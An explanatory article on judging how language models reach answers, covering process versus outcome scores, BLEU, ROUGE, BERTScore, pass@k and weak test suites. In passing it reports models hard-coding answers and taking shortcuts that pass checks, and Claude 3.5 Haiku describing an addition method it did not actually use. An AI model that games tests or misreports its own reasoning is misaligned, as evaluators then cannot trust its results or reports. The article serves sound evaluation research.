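# Judging how a model reached its answer: what BLEU, ROUGE and pass@k miss, and how to compare steps and sub-skills with a reference

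## The question: right answer, or right answer by the intended method?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The same model can translate, summarise, solve mathematics problems and write code. Researchers and companies measure how well it does these things by giving it a benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks, and scoring the output. Most of the familiar scores are proficiency metrics, which measure how good the output is regardless of what produced it.

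An evaluator sometimes wants to know whether a model reached the right answer by the intended method, which is the set of steps or sub-skills the evaluator wants it to use. According to *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* (2025), assessment in mathematics education has long given more weight to the working than to the final answer, with marks for interpreting the problem, planning a solution and justifying the result. A step is one inference, calculation or decision, small enough to be right or wrong on its own. A sub-skill is a reusable ability that a step requires, such as finding a least common multiple.

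Proficiency metrics compare a model's output with something, often a reference answer that the evaluator has written or approved. If the answer is a number, the evaluator checks whether the two are equal. For translations and summaries, where many wordings are acceptable, BLEU and ROUGE count the words and n-grams (runs of n consecutive words or tokens) that the output shares with the reference. For code, evaluators use a test suite, which is a list of inputs, each with the output that a correct program should return. The usual score for code is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts passes the tests (in mathematics, that at least one has the right final answer). Evaluators can also use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output.

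Many models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers want it mainly because it improves performance, but Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* that another model can also read it and look for mistakes.

### Cards and envelopes

Suppose cards come in packs of 20 and envelopes in packs of 17. What is the smallest number of cards someone can buy with an equal number of envelopes? The answer is 340, the least common multiple of 20 and 17 (the smallest number divisible by both).

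One standard method goes through the greatest common divisor (gcd), the largest number that divides both pack sizes:

lcm(a, b) = a × b / gcd(a, b)

Euclid's algorithm finds the gcd by repeated division. Dividing 20 by 17 leaves 3, dividing 17 by 3 leaves 2, dividing 3 by 2 leaves 1, and dividing 2 by 1 leaves 0. The last remainder before zero is the gcd, here 1, so the least common multiple is 20 × 17 / 1 = 340.

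Each of these Python functions returns 340. (The sign `//` divides whole numbers and `%` gives the remainder.)

```python
import math

def by_gcd(cards=20, envelopes=17):
    return cards * envelopes // math.gcd(cards, envelopes)

def by_search(cards=20, envelopes=17):
    n = 1
    while n % cards != 0 or n % envelopes != 0:
        n = n + 1
    return n

def by_constant(cards=20, envelopes=17):
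    lcm = 340
    return lcm
```

The function `by_gcd` derives the answer from the rule above. `by_search` tries 1, 2, 3 and so on until a number fits. `by_constant` returns a hard-coded answer. All three get the same result on a test suite that contains only the original question.

Real models write programs like `by_search` and `by_constant`. In *Evaluating Grounded Reasoning by Code-Assisted LLMs for Mathematics*, Al-Khalili, Howell and Klakow (2025) examined the programs that five models wrote for mathematics problems and found both exhaustive searches and bare constants. One of their examples is the card and envelope question, which StarCoder2, an open model for code, answered with a program that set `lcm = 340`. Their example of a search is GPT-4's program for a question about a drama club and a choir.

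Changing the pack sizes exposes one of the three programs quickly and another only slowly.

| Pack sizes | Right answer | `by_gcd` | `by_search` | `by_constant` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 17 | 340 | right | right | right |
| 20 and 16 | 80 | right | right | wrong (340) |
| 1,000,003 and 999,983 | 999,985,999,949 | right, at once | right, after nearly a trillion tries | wrong (340) |

At ten million tries a second, the search in the last row takes more than a day, while Euclid's algorithm needs five divisions. So the method can matter in practice, because someone who wants to reuse the program on other packs needs it to give correct answers in reasonable time. Checking outputs can't distinguish `by_gcd` from `by_search`, since both are correct for every pair of pack sizes. The difference shows up only in the running time or the code.

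The tester also needs to choose the new numbers carefully. A program that merely multiplied the pack sizes would correctly return 340 for the original question, but for packs of 20 and 16 it would return 320 instead of 80. For packs of 21 and 16, which share no factor greater than 1, it would be right again, so the test would not expose the wrong method.

*ReasonAgain* (2024) uses this kind of change to evaluate models, giving them problems with new input values that require the same reasoning. When a model answers with a program, asking it the new question tests the model but not its original program, because the model can write a new one with `lcm = 80` in it. Testing the original program requires running it on the new values.

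### Outcome scores and process scores

An outcome score depends only on the final result. The textbook-style treatment in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it as a reward for training, but the formula serves equally well for evaluation:

R_out(x, y) = 1 if a verifier accepts answer y to problem x, and 0 otherwise.

A process score marks the steps on the way. In the same notation, with z₁ to z_T for the steps,

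R_proc = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T,

where r_t is the mark for step t, given the problem and the steps up to that point.

The survey *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) notes that a model can reach a wrong answer through mostly correct reasoning, or a right answer through faulty reasoning. For example, a model asked for the least common multiple of 20 and 17 might correctly find that their gcd is 1, then write 20 × 17 = 360 and answer 360. Its outcome score is 0, although only one step is false. Another model might write "20 and 17 are both prime, so the answer is their product, 340". Its outcome score is 1, although 20 is not prime.

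The penalty for a false step is a choice. In the sum above, a false step loses one mark. *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter standard. It counts reasoning as correct only if every step follows from the problem and the steps before it, so a single bad step fails the whole solution.

Neither version tests whether the solution used the intended method. Written out in words, `by_search` is a list of 340 true statements: 1 is not a multiple of both pack sizes, 2 is not, and so on up to 340, which is. A strict marker would find no error in it, but an evaluator who set the question to test knowledge of common divisors would learn nothing about that knowledge. A solution can have a right answer and valid steps without using the intended method, so each of the three needs a separate verdict.

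Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) define the third property in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*. They assume that each problem has a set of strategies experts would accept as legitimate ways of using the ability being tested. A solution is a "solution hack" if its answer is right but it replaces an essential step with a shortcut from outside that set, and so gives no valid, task-appropriate derivation. A solution can differ from the reference without being a hack, and whether a technique counts as a hack depends on the problem. For example, trying candidate roots of an equation is fine where trial is an accepted method and the trials cover every possibility.

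The card and envelope search is hard to classify under this definition. It checks every number from 1 upward, so finding the first number that fits proves it is the smallest. Whether the search bypasses the ability under test depends on what the evaluator meant to test. Al-Khalili and colleagues class unguided searches with the programs that lack mathematical grounding, but a teacher of introductory programming might give this one full marks.

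### How often a right answer hides a bad route

An outcome score would be enough if right answers almost always came from sound reasoning of the intended kind, which may be the case on easy problems. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compared models' solutions with reference solutions on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, and found that the verdicts on the answer and the working very rarely differed. The paper attributes this to the large number of possible answers, which means invalid reasoning seldom reaches the right one.

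On harder problems, models often reach right answers through unsound reasoning. Guo and colleagues had mathematics graduate students read solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B to 146 olympiad-level problems with definite answers. The answers were right 80.1% of the time, but the reasoning was sound only 39.7% of the time. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the models got 13 of 31 answers right, none of them by sound reasoning.

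Yeadon and colleagues used newer models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions. They labelled the answer and the first false step separately in 237 solutions. Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 (about 16%) contained a false step. Guo and colleagues failed about half of the solutions with right answers, but they counted logical gaps and unjustified conclusions as well as false claims. Yeadon and colleagues counted only false claims and let an omitted proof pass, so the two figures do not measure the same thing.

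Ren and colleagues measured how often models took shortcuts, as distinct from making errors. They report hacking rates of 2.2% on common mathematics problems, 28.3% on olympiad-level problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam. Depending on the frontier model, 8.2% to 44.1% of the answers that earned credit relied on shortcuts. An automatic judge produced these rates. On a sample that experts also labelled, the judge flagged 32.4% of solutions and the experts flagged 35.2%, but its labels matched theirs on only about three-quarters of individual solutions. The overall rates are therefore more reliable than the judge's verdict on any one solution.

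The low figure for common problems fits the MATH-500 result. That result should still be treated with some caution, because a language model made the comparison, and automatic judges are weak at catching bad reasoning that reaches the right answer. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) tested four judging models, three of which score solutions step by step. They graded between 69.5% and 93.8% of solutions correctly when both the reasoning and the answer were wrong, but only between 41.6% and 67.8% when the reasoning was invalid and the answer was right. The near-zero count of bad routes on MATH-500 could therefore be partly due to the judge missing some.

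### Three places to look for a method

So far, "the method" has meant whatever the model wrote. An evaluator can look for the method in the submitted program or text, in the written reasoning, or in the computation inside the model.

A submitted program is the easiest of these to inspect. The Python interpreter runs the code as written, so the algorithm in the code is the one that produced 340. But the code doesn't show how the model came to write it. The model may have reproduced `by_gcd` whole from its training text, and the line `lcm = 340` looks the same whether the model recalled the number or multiplied 20 by 17 internally while generating the line.

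A model's written reasoning can differ from the program it submits. The model could explain Euclid's algorithm correctly in its chain of thought and then submit `by_constant`. An evaluator who scored only the explanation would credit the model with a method its program doesn't use.

Written reasoning can also differ from the computation inside the model. Reasoning is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer, and the survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that visible steps alone don't establish this. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two parallel paths, one that estimates the rough size of the sum and another that determines its last digit. But when the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the school method of carrying the 1.

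*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites this case as evidence that written reasoning can leave out the shortcut behind an answer. The case supports a slightly narrower claim, because the model gave its account when asked afterwards, not as a chain of thought before answering. Anthropic also says that its tracing captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and that understanding the trace for a prompt of a few dozen words takes hours of human work.

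Measuring one of these places does not automatically measure the others. A classifier that recognises `by_gcd` evaluates code, and a score that matches written steps with reference steps evaluates text. The score needs separate evidence before anyone treats it as a measure of what the network did. Changing the question and observing the response, as with the pack sizes, does not remove that need. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency*, argue that such controlled changes are stronger evidence of transferable reasoning than a single successful solution, but they accept that different internal mechanisms may produce similar responses.

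Where to look depends on the purpose. Someone who will run the program on next year's pack sizes should study the program, while someone who plans to rely on a model's stated reasons for a decision needs to know whether those reasons actually led to the decision.

### When the method does not matter

Sometimes any correct result will do, and a full check is available. In Google DeepMind's FunSearch, a language model proposes programs, many of them useless, and another program discards the failures and tests the output of the rest, according to Scientific American. The team tried it on the cap set problem, which grew out of the card game Set and involves finding how large a collection of cards can be without containing a valid "set" of three. A computer can check any proposed collection directly, and its validity doesn't depend on how the model arrived at it.

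One of the hacks that Ren and colleagues describe would be acceptable on these terms. The problem gave a 32-digit number and asked for the six consecutive primes whose product it is. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tried nearby primes until six in a row multiplied to the right number. Ren and colleagues object that this replaced the number theory the problem was meant to test, and the solution is indeed weak evidence of that ability. But a whole number has only one prime factorisation, so the multiplication proves the answer correct, which is enough for anyone who only needs the six primes.

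The check does have to be complete. This is easy for the number 340, where we only need to confirm that 340 is a multiple of both pack sizes and that none of the 16 smaller multiples of 20 is a multiple of 17. It is harder for a program that should handle any pack sizes, because a test suite covers only the pairs someone thought to include, and `by_constant` passes if the only pair is 20 and 17.

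## What BLEU and ROUGE compute, and what they cannot see

A translation is harder for a program to check than whether 340 is a multiple of both 20 and 17. People can judge translations, but that takes too much time and money for a team that adjusts its system every day. In 2002 Papineni and colleagues at IBM proposed BLEU as an automatic substitute for human judges. In 2004 Lin proposed ROUGE, which does a similar job for summaries. Both metrics compare the text being tested, called the candidate, with one or more references.

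### BLEU

BLEU starts with precision, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in a reference. Repetition would inflate this share, because every word of "340 340 340 340" occurs in a reference that contains 340 once. BLEU therefore clips each n-gram's count to the most times it occurs in any single reference. This candidate's single-word precision is then 1 out of 4.

Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, set out the full calculation. For each n-gram length n,

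pₙ = clipped matches in all candidate sentences / n-grams in all candidate sentences

Very short candidates would still do well, since the single word "340" has a precision of 1. Recall, the share of the reference that the candidate covers, would expose them. But recall is hard to define with several references, because a good translation should resemble one of them and needn't cover them all. BLEU uses a brevity penalty instead. If c is the total length of the candidates and r the total length of the references (counting, for each sentence, the reference closest in length to the candidate), then

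BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise.

The score is this penalty times a geometric mean of the precisions, usually for n from 1 to 4 with equal weights:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The totals run over a whole corpus (here, all the sentences in a test set) because Papineni and colleagues wanted to score translation systems, and single sentences give erratic results. A geometric mean is zero if any factor is zero, so a short sentence often scores zero because no run of four words matches the reference. Over thousands of sentences, at least one such run nearly always matches.

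### ROUGE

A summary can fail by leaving things out, so Lin built ROUGE-N on recall:

ROUGE-N = matching n-grams / n-grams in the reference

ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If it has L words, the reference m and the candidate n, then recall is L/m and precision is L/n. Lin's formula lets the evaluator weight recall more heavily. With equal weights it becomes the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two:

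F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2L / (m + n)

Researchers often report F1 for ROUGE-N as well.

### A false solution and a sound one

Take the card and envelope problem again, with this reference solution of 13 words:

> 17 is prime and does not divide 20 so the lcm is 340

Candidate A drops one word, which makes its reasoning false:

> 17 is prime and does divide 20 so the lcm is 340

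Candidate B is terse but sound, if "factor" means a factor greater than 1:

> they share no factor hence multiply them 340

| | Candidate A (false) | Candidate B (sound) |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 12 | 8 |
| Matching single words | 12 of 12 | 1 of 8 |
| Matching 2-grams | 10 of 11 | 0 of 7 |
| Matching 3-grams | 8 of 10 | 0 of 6 |
| Matching 4-grams | 6 of 9 | 0 of 5 |
| Brevity penalty | e^(1 − 13/12) = 0.920 | e^(1 − 13/8) = 0.535 |
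| BLEU | 0.77 | 0 |
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 0.96 | 0.10 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.96 | 0.10 |

For A, the geometric mean is (1 × 10/11 × 8/10 × 6/9)^(1/4) = 0.834, and multiplying it by the brevity penalty gives a BLEU score of 0.920 × 0.834 = 0.77. The longest common subsequence of A and the reference is all of A, so ROUGE-L is 2 × 12 / (13 + 12) = 0.96. B shares only "340" with the reference, so both versions of ROUGE are 2 × 1 / (13 + 8) = 0.10. B's BLEU score is zero because it shares no 2-grams with the reference.

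The zero comes partly from using BLEU on one sentence. A common remedy adds 1 to the matches and to the totals for every n above 1. A then gets 0.78 and B gets 0.07, so the order stays the same. Scored together as a corpus of two sentences, A and B get 0.39, which does not show that one of them is false.

Adding a second reference in B's words would give B a perfect score. It would not lower A's score, and another sound solution worded differently from both references would still score low, as B did. A plain check of the final answer does better than BLEU or ROUGE here, since it at least gives A and B the same score.

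### Scrambled sentences with the same score

Dropping a word is one way to damage a sentence cheaply. Callison-Burch and colleagues found another, which costs nothing at all. BLEU rewards word order only inside matching n-grams. Someone can therefore cut a candidate wherever two neighbouring words fail to match the reference, shuffle the pieces, and keep every match. Cutting A between "does" and "divide" gives "divide 20 so the lcm is 340 17 is prime and does", which also has a BLEU of 0.77. (ROUGE-L does register the change and falls to 0.56.)

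A candidate with k words and b matching 2-grams can be arranged in (k − b)! ways that keep those matches. Callison-Burch and colleagues give the example of an 18-word machine translation about a prisoner who "appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane". It had 10 matching 2-grams, so there are 8! = 40,320 arrangements, including one that begins "which will he was, when taken". For some sentences from the same evaluation, the number passed 10^73. Words that match nothing can also be replaced without lowering the score, so "when" and "taken" could become "black" and "helicopters".

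The paper assumes, reasonably, that people would mark these scrambled sentences down, but nobody rated them. Its evidence from real systems is more useful. In a 2005 evaluation of Arabic-to-English translation run by NIST, the US standards institute, the entry that human judges ranked first came sixth by BLEU score. The paper compares a sentence from that entry with one from the system that came second by BLEU score. The reference said that an Iranian minister would boycott a conference. The judges' preferred entry had "will not attend", which matches no words in "would boycott", and the judges gave it 5 and 4 out of 5 for conveying the meaning. The other system left out the boycott and got 3 and 2, although the two sentences had similar numbers of matching n-grams.

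That entry was unusual because English speakers had edited the machine's output. BLEU tracked the judges' ratings of meaning well across the other six systems (R² = 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect linear fit), but R² fell to 0.14 when the edited entry was included. The six were all statistical systems of the same type, and most had been tuned to raise BLEU.

Callison-Burch and colleagues then tested whether BLEU is unreliable for comparing systems that use different approaches. They compared Systran, which translated by hand-written rules, with a statistical system deliberately weakened by training on 1/64 of the available data. The weakened system had a slightly higher BLEU score, but three judges who rated 300 sentences from each system found Systran's translations much better than one would expect from its BLEU score. Comparing solutions reached by different methods poses a similar problem,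 because a different method usually brings different words.

### Matching meanings instead of words

Later metrics try to give credit for different wording. METEOR, which Banerjee and Lavie introduced in 2005, also matches words with the same stem ("divide" and "divides") and synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database. From the precision P and recall R of single words, the original version computes

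METEOR = 10PR / (R + 9P) × (1 − 0.5 × (chunks / matches)³)

A chunk is an unbroken run of matching words. Scrambled text has more chunks, so it gets a larger penalty. Candidate A has 12 matches in two chunks and scores 0.93. Candidate B scores about 0.08, even if the synonym list pairs "hence" with "so". METEOR does not capture that sharing no factor and being a prime that doesn't divide 20 are two ways to reach the same conclusion.

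BERTScore replaces the dictionary with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a token. A pretrained language model such as BERT computes it from the token and its context, so tokens used in similar ways tend to get similar lists. The cosine of the angle between two lists measures how alike they are. According to the formula in Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *FinNuE*, BERTScore finds the most similar token in the other sentence for each token w:

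sim(w, other sentence) = the largest cosine between w and any token there

Averaging this over the reference's tokens gives recall, averaging over the candidate's tokens gives precision, and F1 combines them as before. The evaluator can also give rare words more weight.

BLEURT learns the score itself. A BERT model takes the reference and candidate as input, and a final layer turns the result into a quality score (Anschütz, Lozano and Groh, 2023, *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*). Its developers trained it first on altered Wikipedia sentences and then on human ratings of translations.

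Metrics that use embeddings fix some of the problems with counting words. *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics* (2020) tested the metrics on human-written image captions. Removing every "a" from the captions lowered BLEU by 53.8%, METEOR by 17.9% and the embedding-based BERTScore by 12.9%. The meaning hardly changes without "a", so a smaller drop is better.

How well BERTScore distinguishes paraphrases from texts with different meanings depends on the model it uses. *Reverse Engineering User Stories from Code using Large Language Models* (2025) compared 60 pairs of user stories, short descriptions of what someone wants from a piece of software. On BLEU, paraphrases scored 65 out of 100 and pairs with different meanings scored 56. On ROUGE, the scores were 55 and 50. BERTScore with the model bert-base-uncased separated the two groups clearly, at 85 and 60, but with two larger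 models, pairs with different meanings still scored 81 and 84. Sixty pairs is a small sample, but these differences are a reason to check which model BERTScore uses before applying a fixed threshold.

### Negations and changed numbers

Candidate A is a hard case for BERTScore too, because averaging over tokens gives a single word little influence, even when that word reverses the meaning. All 12 of the candidate's words have an identical partner in the reference, and only the reference's "not" has none. If identical words counted as perfect matches and "not" as no match, the F1 would be 0.96, the same as for ROUGE-L. The actual score will differ somewhat, because removing "not" shifts the embeddings of the words around it and "not" will partially match another word.

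*DEMETR* (Karpinska, Raj and colleagues, 2022) tests whether each metric scores a translation lower after an error is introduced. It uses about 31,000 English translations and 35 kinds of error, introduced one at a time. A tie counts as a failure. The errors it classes as critical include negations, wrong numbers and missing subjects.

| Metric | Right on all errors | Right on critical errors |
|---|---|---|
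| BLEU | 78.7% | 80.3% |
| ROUGE-2 | 66.6% | 76.9% |
| METEOR | 73.6% | 83.0% |
| BERTScore | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| BLEURT-20 | 98.1% | 98.8% |

The learned metrics do very well, but the test is easier than choosing between A and B because it compares a sentence with a damaged copy of itself, so only the damage differs. Even BLEU passes on A: it gives A 0.77 and an undamaged copy of the reference 1. To rank A below B, a metric would have to deduct more for the missing "not" than for B's unfamiliar wording.

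Karpinska and colleagues measured the drop as a fraction of what the metric takes off for an empty translation:

z = (score of original − score of damaged copy) / (score of original − score of empty text)

BERTScore's average z was 0.044 for a wrong number, such as saying a consulate opened in 1997 instead of 1979. Lowercasing the whole sentence, which changes nothing important, gave 0.33. BLEURT-20's z was 0.05 for a wrong number, 0.15 for a negation and 0.17 for repeating the last word four times, so by this measure it penalized the repetition slightly more than a reversal of the translation's meaning.

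In an example from Anschütz and colleagues, BLEURT-20 gave 0.67 to a sentence that paraphrased the reference but also negated it. They then retrained a small version of BLEURT on tens of thousands of sentence pairs, labelling negated pairs 0 and paraphrases 1. After retraining, z rose to 0.93 for a negation but only to 0.09 for a wrong number. Training can therefore correct the weakness on negation. The training pairs were mostly about negation, and the improvement seems to have carried over to antonyms but hardly at all to numbers.

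Numbers matter most in a calculation, and Huang and colleagues tested how BERTScore handles them in financial text. It gave 0.97 to a pair of sentences even though revenue rose by 2% in one and by 20% in the other. It also rated "4%" closer to "40%" than to "3.56%", partly because it matches 4 with 40, which are one token each, while the model's tokenizer splits 3.56 into three.

In their larger test, the researchers changed a number in a sentence several times and checked whether BERTScore rated the nearest value as more similar than the farthest. It did so in 92% of cases with random changes and 83% with changes that followed rules, such as moving the decimal point. When they compared changes across two different sentences, accuracy on the rule-based changes was 48%, no better than guessing. A version of BERT with further training on financial documents did no better. The comparison across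 sentences is somewhat harsh because it uses absolute difference, so a change from 1,000 to 1,010 counts as larger than one from 1 to 5, and many readers would disagree. The comparison within one sentence has less of this problem, and BERTScore still got about one in six of the rule-based cases wrong.

In a mathematical solution, a metric that is barely sensitive to digits will rate the incorrect step "20 × 17 = 360" as nearly the same as the correct "20 × 17 = 340", because they differ by only one digit.

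### Why researchers still use them

Callison-Burch and colleagues still recommended BLEU for tracking broad changes to a single system, comparing systems that work in similar ways, and tuning a system's settings automatically. Those tasks need thousands of scores, and the same text must get the same score every time. They advised against using BLEU to compare very different systems, or to detect improvements that are rare in the test set or that BLEU models badly, and restoring a missing "not" can be both.

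Another advantage of counting words is that anyone can trace a BLEU score back to the words that matched. Karpinska and colleagues name opacity as a major reason some translation researchers avoid learned metrics. BLEU also works in any language with a reference translation, whereas BLEURT-20's developers had checked it against human ratings in only 13 languages. The learned metrics still need a reference, as BLEU does, and *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) lists this among the limits of BERTScore.

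Reiter (2026) writes in *NLG Evaluation* that by 2010, translation papers were expected to report BLEU and summarization papers ROUGE. He argues that comparing a text with a human reference now works less well, because language models sometimes write better than the person who wrote the reference. A better text would then score lower for differing from the reference.

Researchers still use BLEU and ROUGE widely. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 papers on text generation published between 2020 and 2025, and had people check samples of the results. BLEU appeared in 81.5% of the papers on machine translation, while ROUGE and BERTScore were the most common automatic metrics for summaries. The share of papers using LLM judges rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, but about 95% of papers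 still used automatic metrics, often alongside a judge.

Yang and colleagues call this "metric inertia" and trace part of it to older datasets, which usually have only one reference per item and so encourage researchers to use a quick count of shared words. They left out tasks whose output a program can verify, so their figures don't show how often researchers use BLEU or ROUGE on mathematical reasoning. In a sample of 50 papers, they found that researchers stated which quality of the text a metric was supposed to measure in only 21% to 36% of the metric's mentions.

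## What pass@k computes, and what it cannot see

Counting shared words works no better for programs than for solutions in prose. `by_gcd` and `by_search` share few lines, yet both return the least common multiple, and changing one character can break either. But an evaluator can run a program, unlike a translation.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, and HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 hand-written Python problems with tests. They argued for scoring code with tests because BLEU can't allow for all the different programs that do the same thing as the reference, and because human developers already judge code by tests. When they computed BLEU scores for Codex's programs, the scores of correct and wrong programs for the same problem overlapped considerably, so a higher BLEU score need not mean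 that more programs work.

### From a success rate to pass@k

Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and a benchmark's score is the average over its problems. The evaluator doesn't know p. One could simply make k attempts and see whether any passes, but a single yes or no per problem gives a noisy score. Chen and colleagues make n attempts instead, with n at least as large as k, count the c attempts that pass, and compute

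pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. C(n, k) counts all possible groups of k attempts from the n, and C(n − c, k) counts the groups with only failures. With four attempts, one success and k = 2, there are six possible pairs, and three of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5.

This estimator is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions of the experiment it averages to the true pass@k. The attempts in any given group of k all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The estimator averages over every group of k attempts, so the expected share of all-failure groups is also (1 − p)^k.

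Substituting the observed success rate, c/n, for p in the first formula underestimates pass@k on average when k is above 1. The curve flattens as p rises, so overestimating p raises the result less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

The numbers in the estimator get very large (C(200, 100) has 59 digits), so Chen and colleagues multiply out a simplified form term by term. A short function does the same:

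```python
def pass_at_k(n, c, k):
    all_fail = 1.0
    for i in range(n - c + 1, n + 1):
        all_fail *= 1 - k / i
    return 1 - all_fail
```

### A high score from rare successes

Chen and colleagues used n = 200. If 4 of the 200 attempts pass, then for k = 100

C(196, 100) / C(200, 100) = (100 × 99 × 98 × 97) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197) = 0.06

and pass@100 is about 0.94, although only 2% of the attempts worked. This is an estimate from one run. If the true success rate is exactly 2%, the true pass@100 is 1 − 0.98^100 = 0.87. Three successes would have given an estimate of 0.88, and five would have given 0.97.

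A pass@100 of 0.94 is useful to someone who can make 100 attempts and recognise one that works, such as a programmer with a thorough test suite. Someone who sees a single suggestion from a coding assistant can't do this. Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions, solved 77.5% of HumanEval problems when only one of 100 attempts had to be correct. It solved 44.5% when the researchers picked the attempt with the highest average log-probability per token under the model, and 37.7% when it had only one attempt.

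The score also depends on the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. For one of the smaller models, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because a higher temperature makes the attempts more varied, and so makes it more likely that one of them works. Two pass@100 scores are hard to compare if only one team tuned the temperature for k = 100.

### How much guessing can earn

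In mathematics, a lucky guess can earn credit. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a common source of test problems, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A random guess is right one time in 1,000, but the chance that at least one of 1,024 random guesses is right is 1 − 0.999^1024, or 64%.

| Possible answers | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@100 | pass@1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
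| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 9.5% | 64% |
| 30 | 3.3% | 24% | 97% | nearly 100% |

The second row matches a set of probability problems used in *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025), where the test answers take only 30 different values. A 7-billion-parameter model reached a pass@k of 1 on that set with 8,192 attempts. Models don't guess uniformly, so the table shows only what luck could contribute, but that is enough to make a perfect score at such a large k weak evidence of reasoning.

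Researchers often choose a large k on purpose. According to *AGPO* (2026), recent work has widely adopted pass@k to measure a model's "reasoning capability boundary", the range of problems it can solve at all. Lucky guesses matter much less at small k. For example, *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (Le, Hua and Chawla, 2026) reports pass@8 on AIME problems, where uniform guessing would earn less than one percentage point.

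### Requiring a minimum success rate

Dragoi and colleagues propose a score that limits the credit for luck. Cover@tau is the share of problems on which at least a proportion tau of the attempts are correct:

Cover@tau = (number of problems with pᵢ ≥ tau) / (number of problems)

where pᵢ is the success rate on problem i. They illustrate it with two imaginary models. Model A succeeds half the time on every problem, while model B always succeeds on half the problems and never on the rest.

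| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| pass@10 | 0.999 | 0.5 |
| Cover@0.2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cover@0.8 | 0 | 0.5 |

On pass@10, A looks far better. Cover@0.8 reverses the order, because A doesn't solve any problem reliably.

The two scores are closely related. Dragoi and colleagues prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@tau over all thresholds:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − tau)^(k−1) × Cover@tau d(tau)

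For k = 1, every success-rate threshold has the same weight. For k = 100, thresholds below 5% carry 99.4% of the weight, so pass@100 mostly measures whether a model ever succeeds.

The choice of threshold can change which model scores higher. On a set of integration problems, Dragoi and colleagues compared versions of one model trained with different kinds of reinforcement learning (training that rewards correct answers). The version trained with the GRPO method scored higher than the one trained with KL-Cov on Cover@0.2 (66.0% to 62.0%) but lower on Cover@0.8 (48.7% to 56.3%).

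An evaluator should set tau well above the success rate of guessing. A tau of 0.2 is ample for AIME problems, but on four-option multiple-choice questions, uniform guessing succeeds 25% of the time and would exceed that threshold on every question.

Even with a threshold of 1, Cover@tau wouldn't detect a bad method that gives the right answer every time, such as always treating 20 and 17 as primes and multiplying them. Dragoi and colleagues acknowledge that the metric doesn't assess whether the reasoning is sound. They suggest combining it with a check that does, as in CoT-Pass@k, which counts an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct.

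### Tests that accept wrong programs

All these scores for code depend on the tests, which may be too weak. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, raised the average number of tests per HumanEval problem from under 10 to 764. They had ChatGPT write some inputs, altered those automatically to make many more, and compared each program's output with that of a reference program. Across 26 models, pass@k fell by as much as 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on k, and two open models that had scored below ChatGPT moved above it.

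One of the programs they caught was supposed to return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. ChatGPT's version sorted them and then converted the result to a Python set, which doesn't keep order. The original tests happened to use inputs for which the order came out right.

Those models are old, but harder benchmarks have the same problem. SWE-bench takes its 2,294 tasks from real issues in 12 Python projects. A model reads the issue and submits a patch (a set of changes to the project's code), and the benchmark runs tests on the patched code. Many researchers use SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human developers screened.

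*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) rechecked three tools' patches that had passed on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the project's developers changed when they fixed the issue. When the researchers ran all the developers' tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed. They then had a language model write tests to compare each patch with the developers' fix, and 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently from that fix.

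A difference in behaviour isn't always a mistake, so Wang and colleagues examined 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them definitely wrong. They estimate that about 11% of all passing patches are wrong, which inflates the tools' scores by roughly 6 percentage points.

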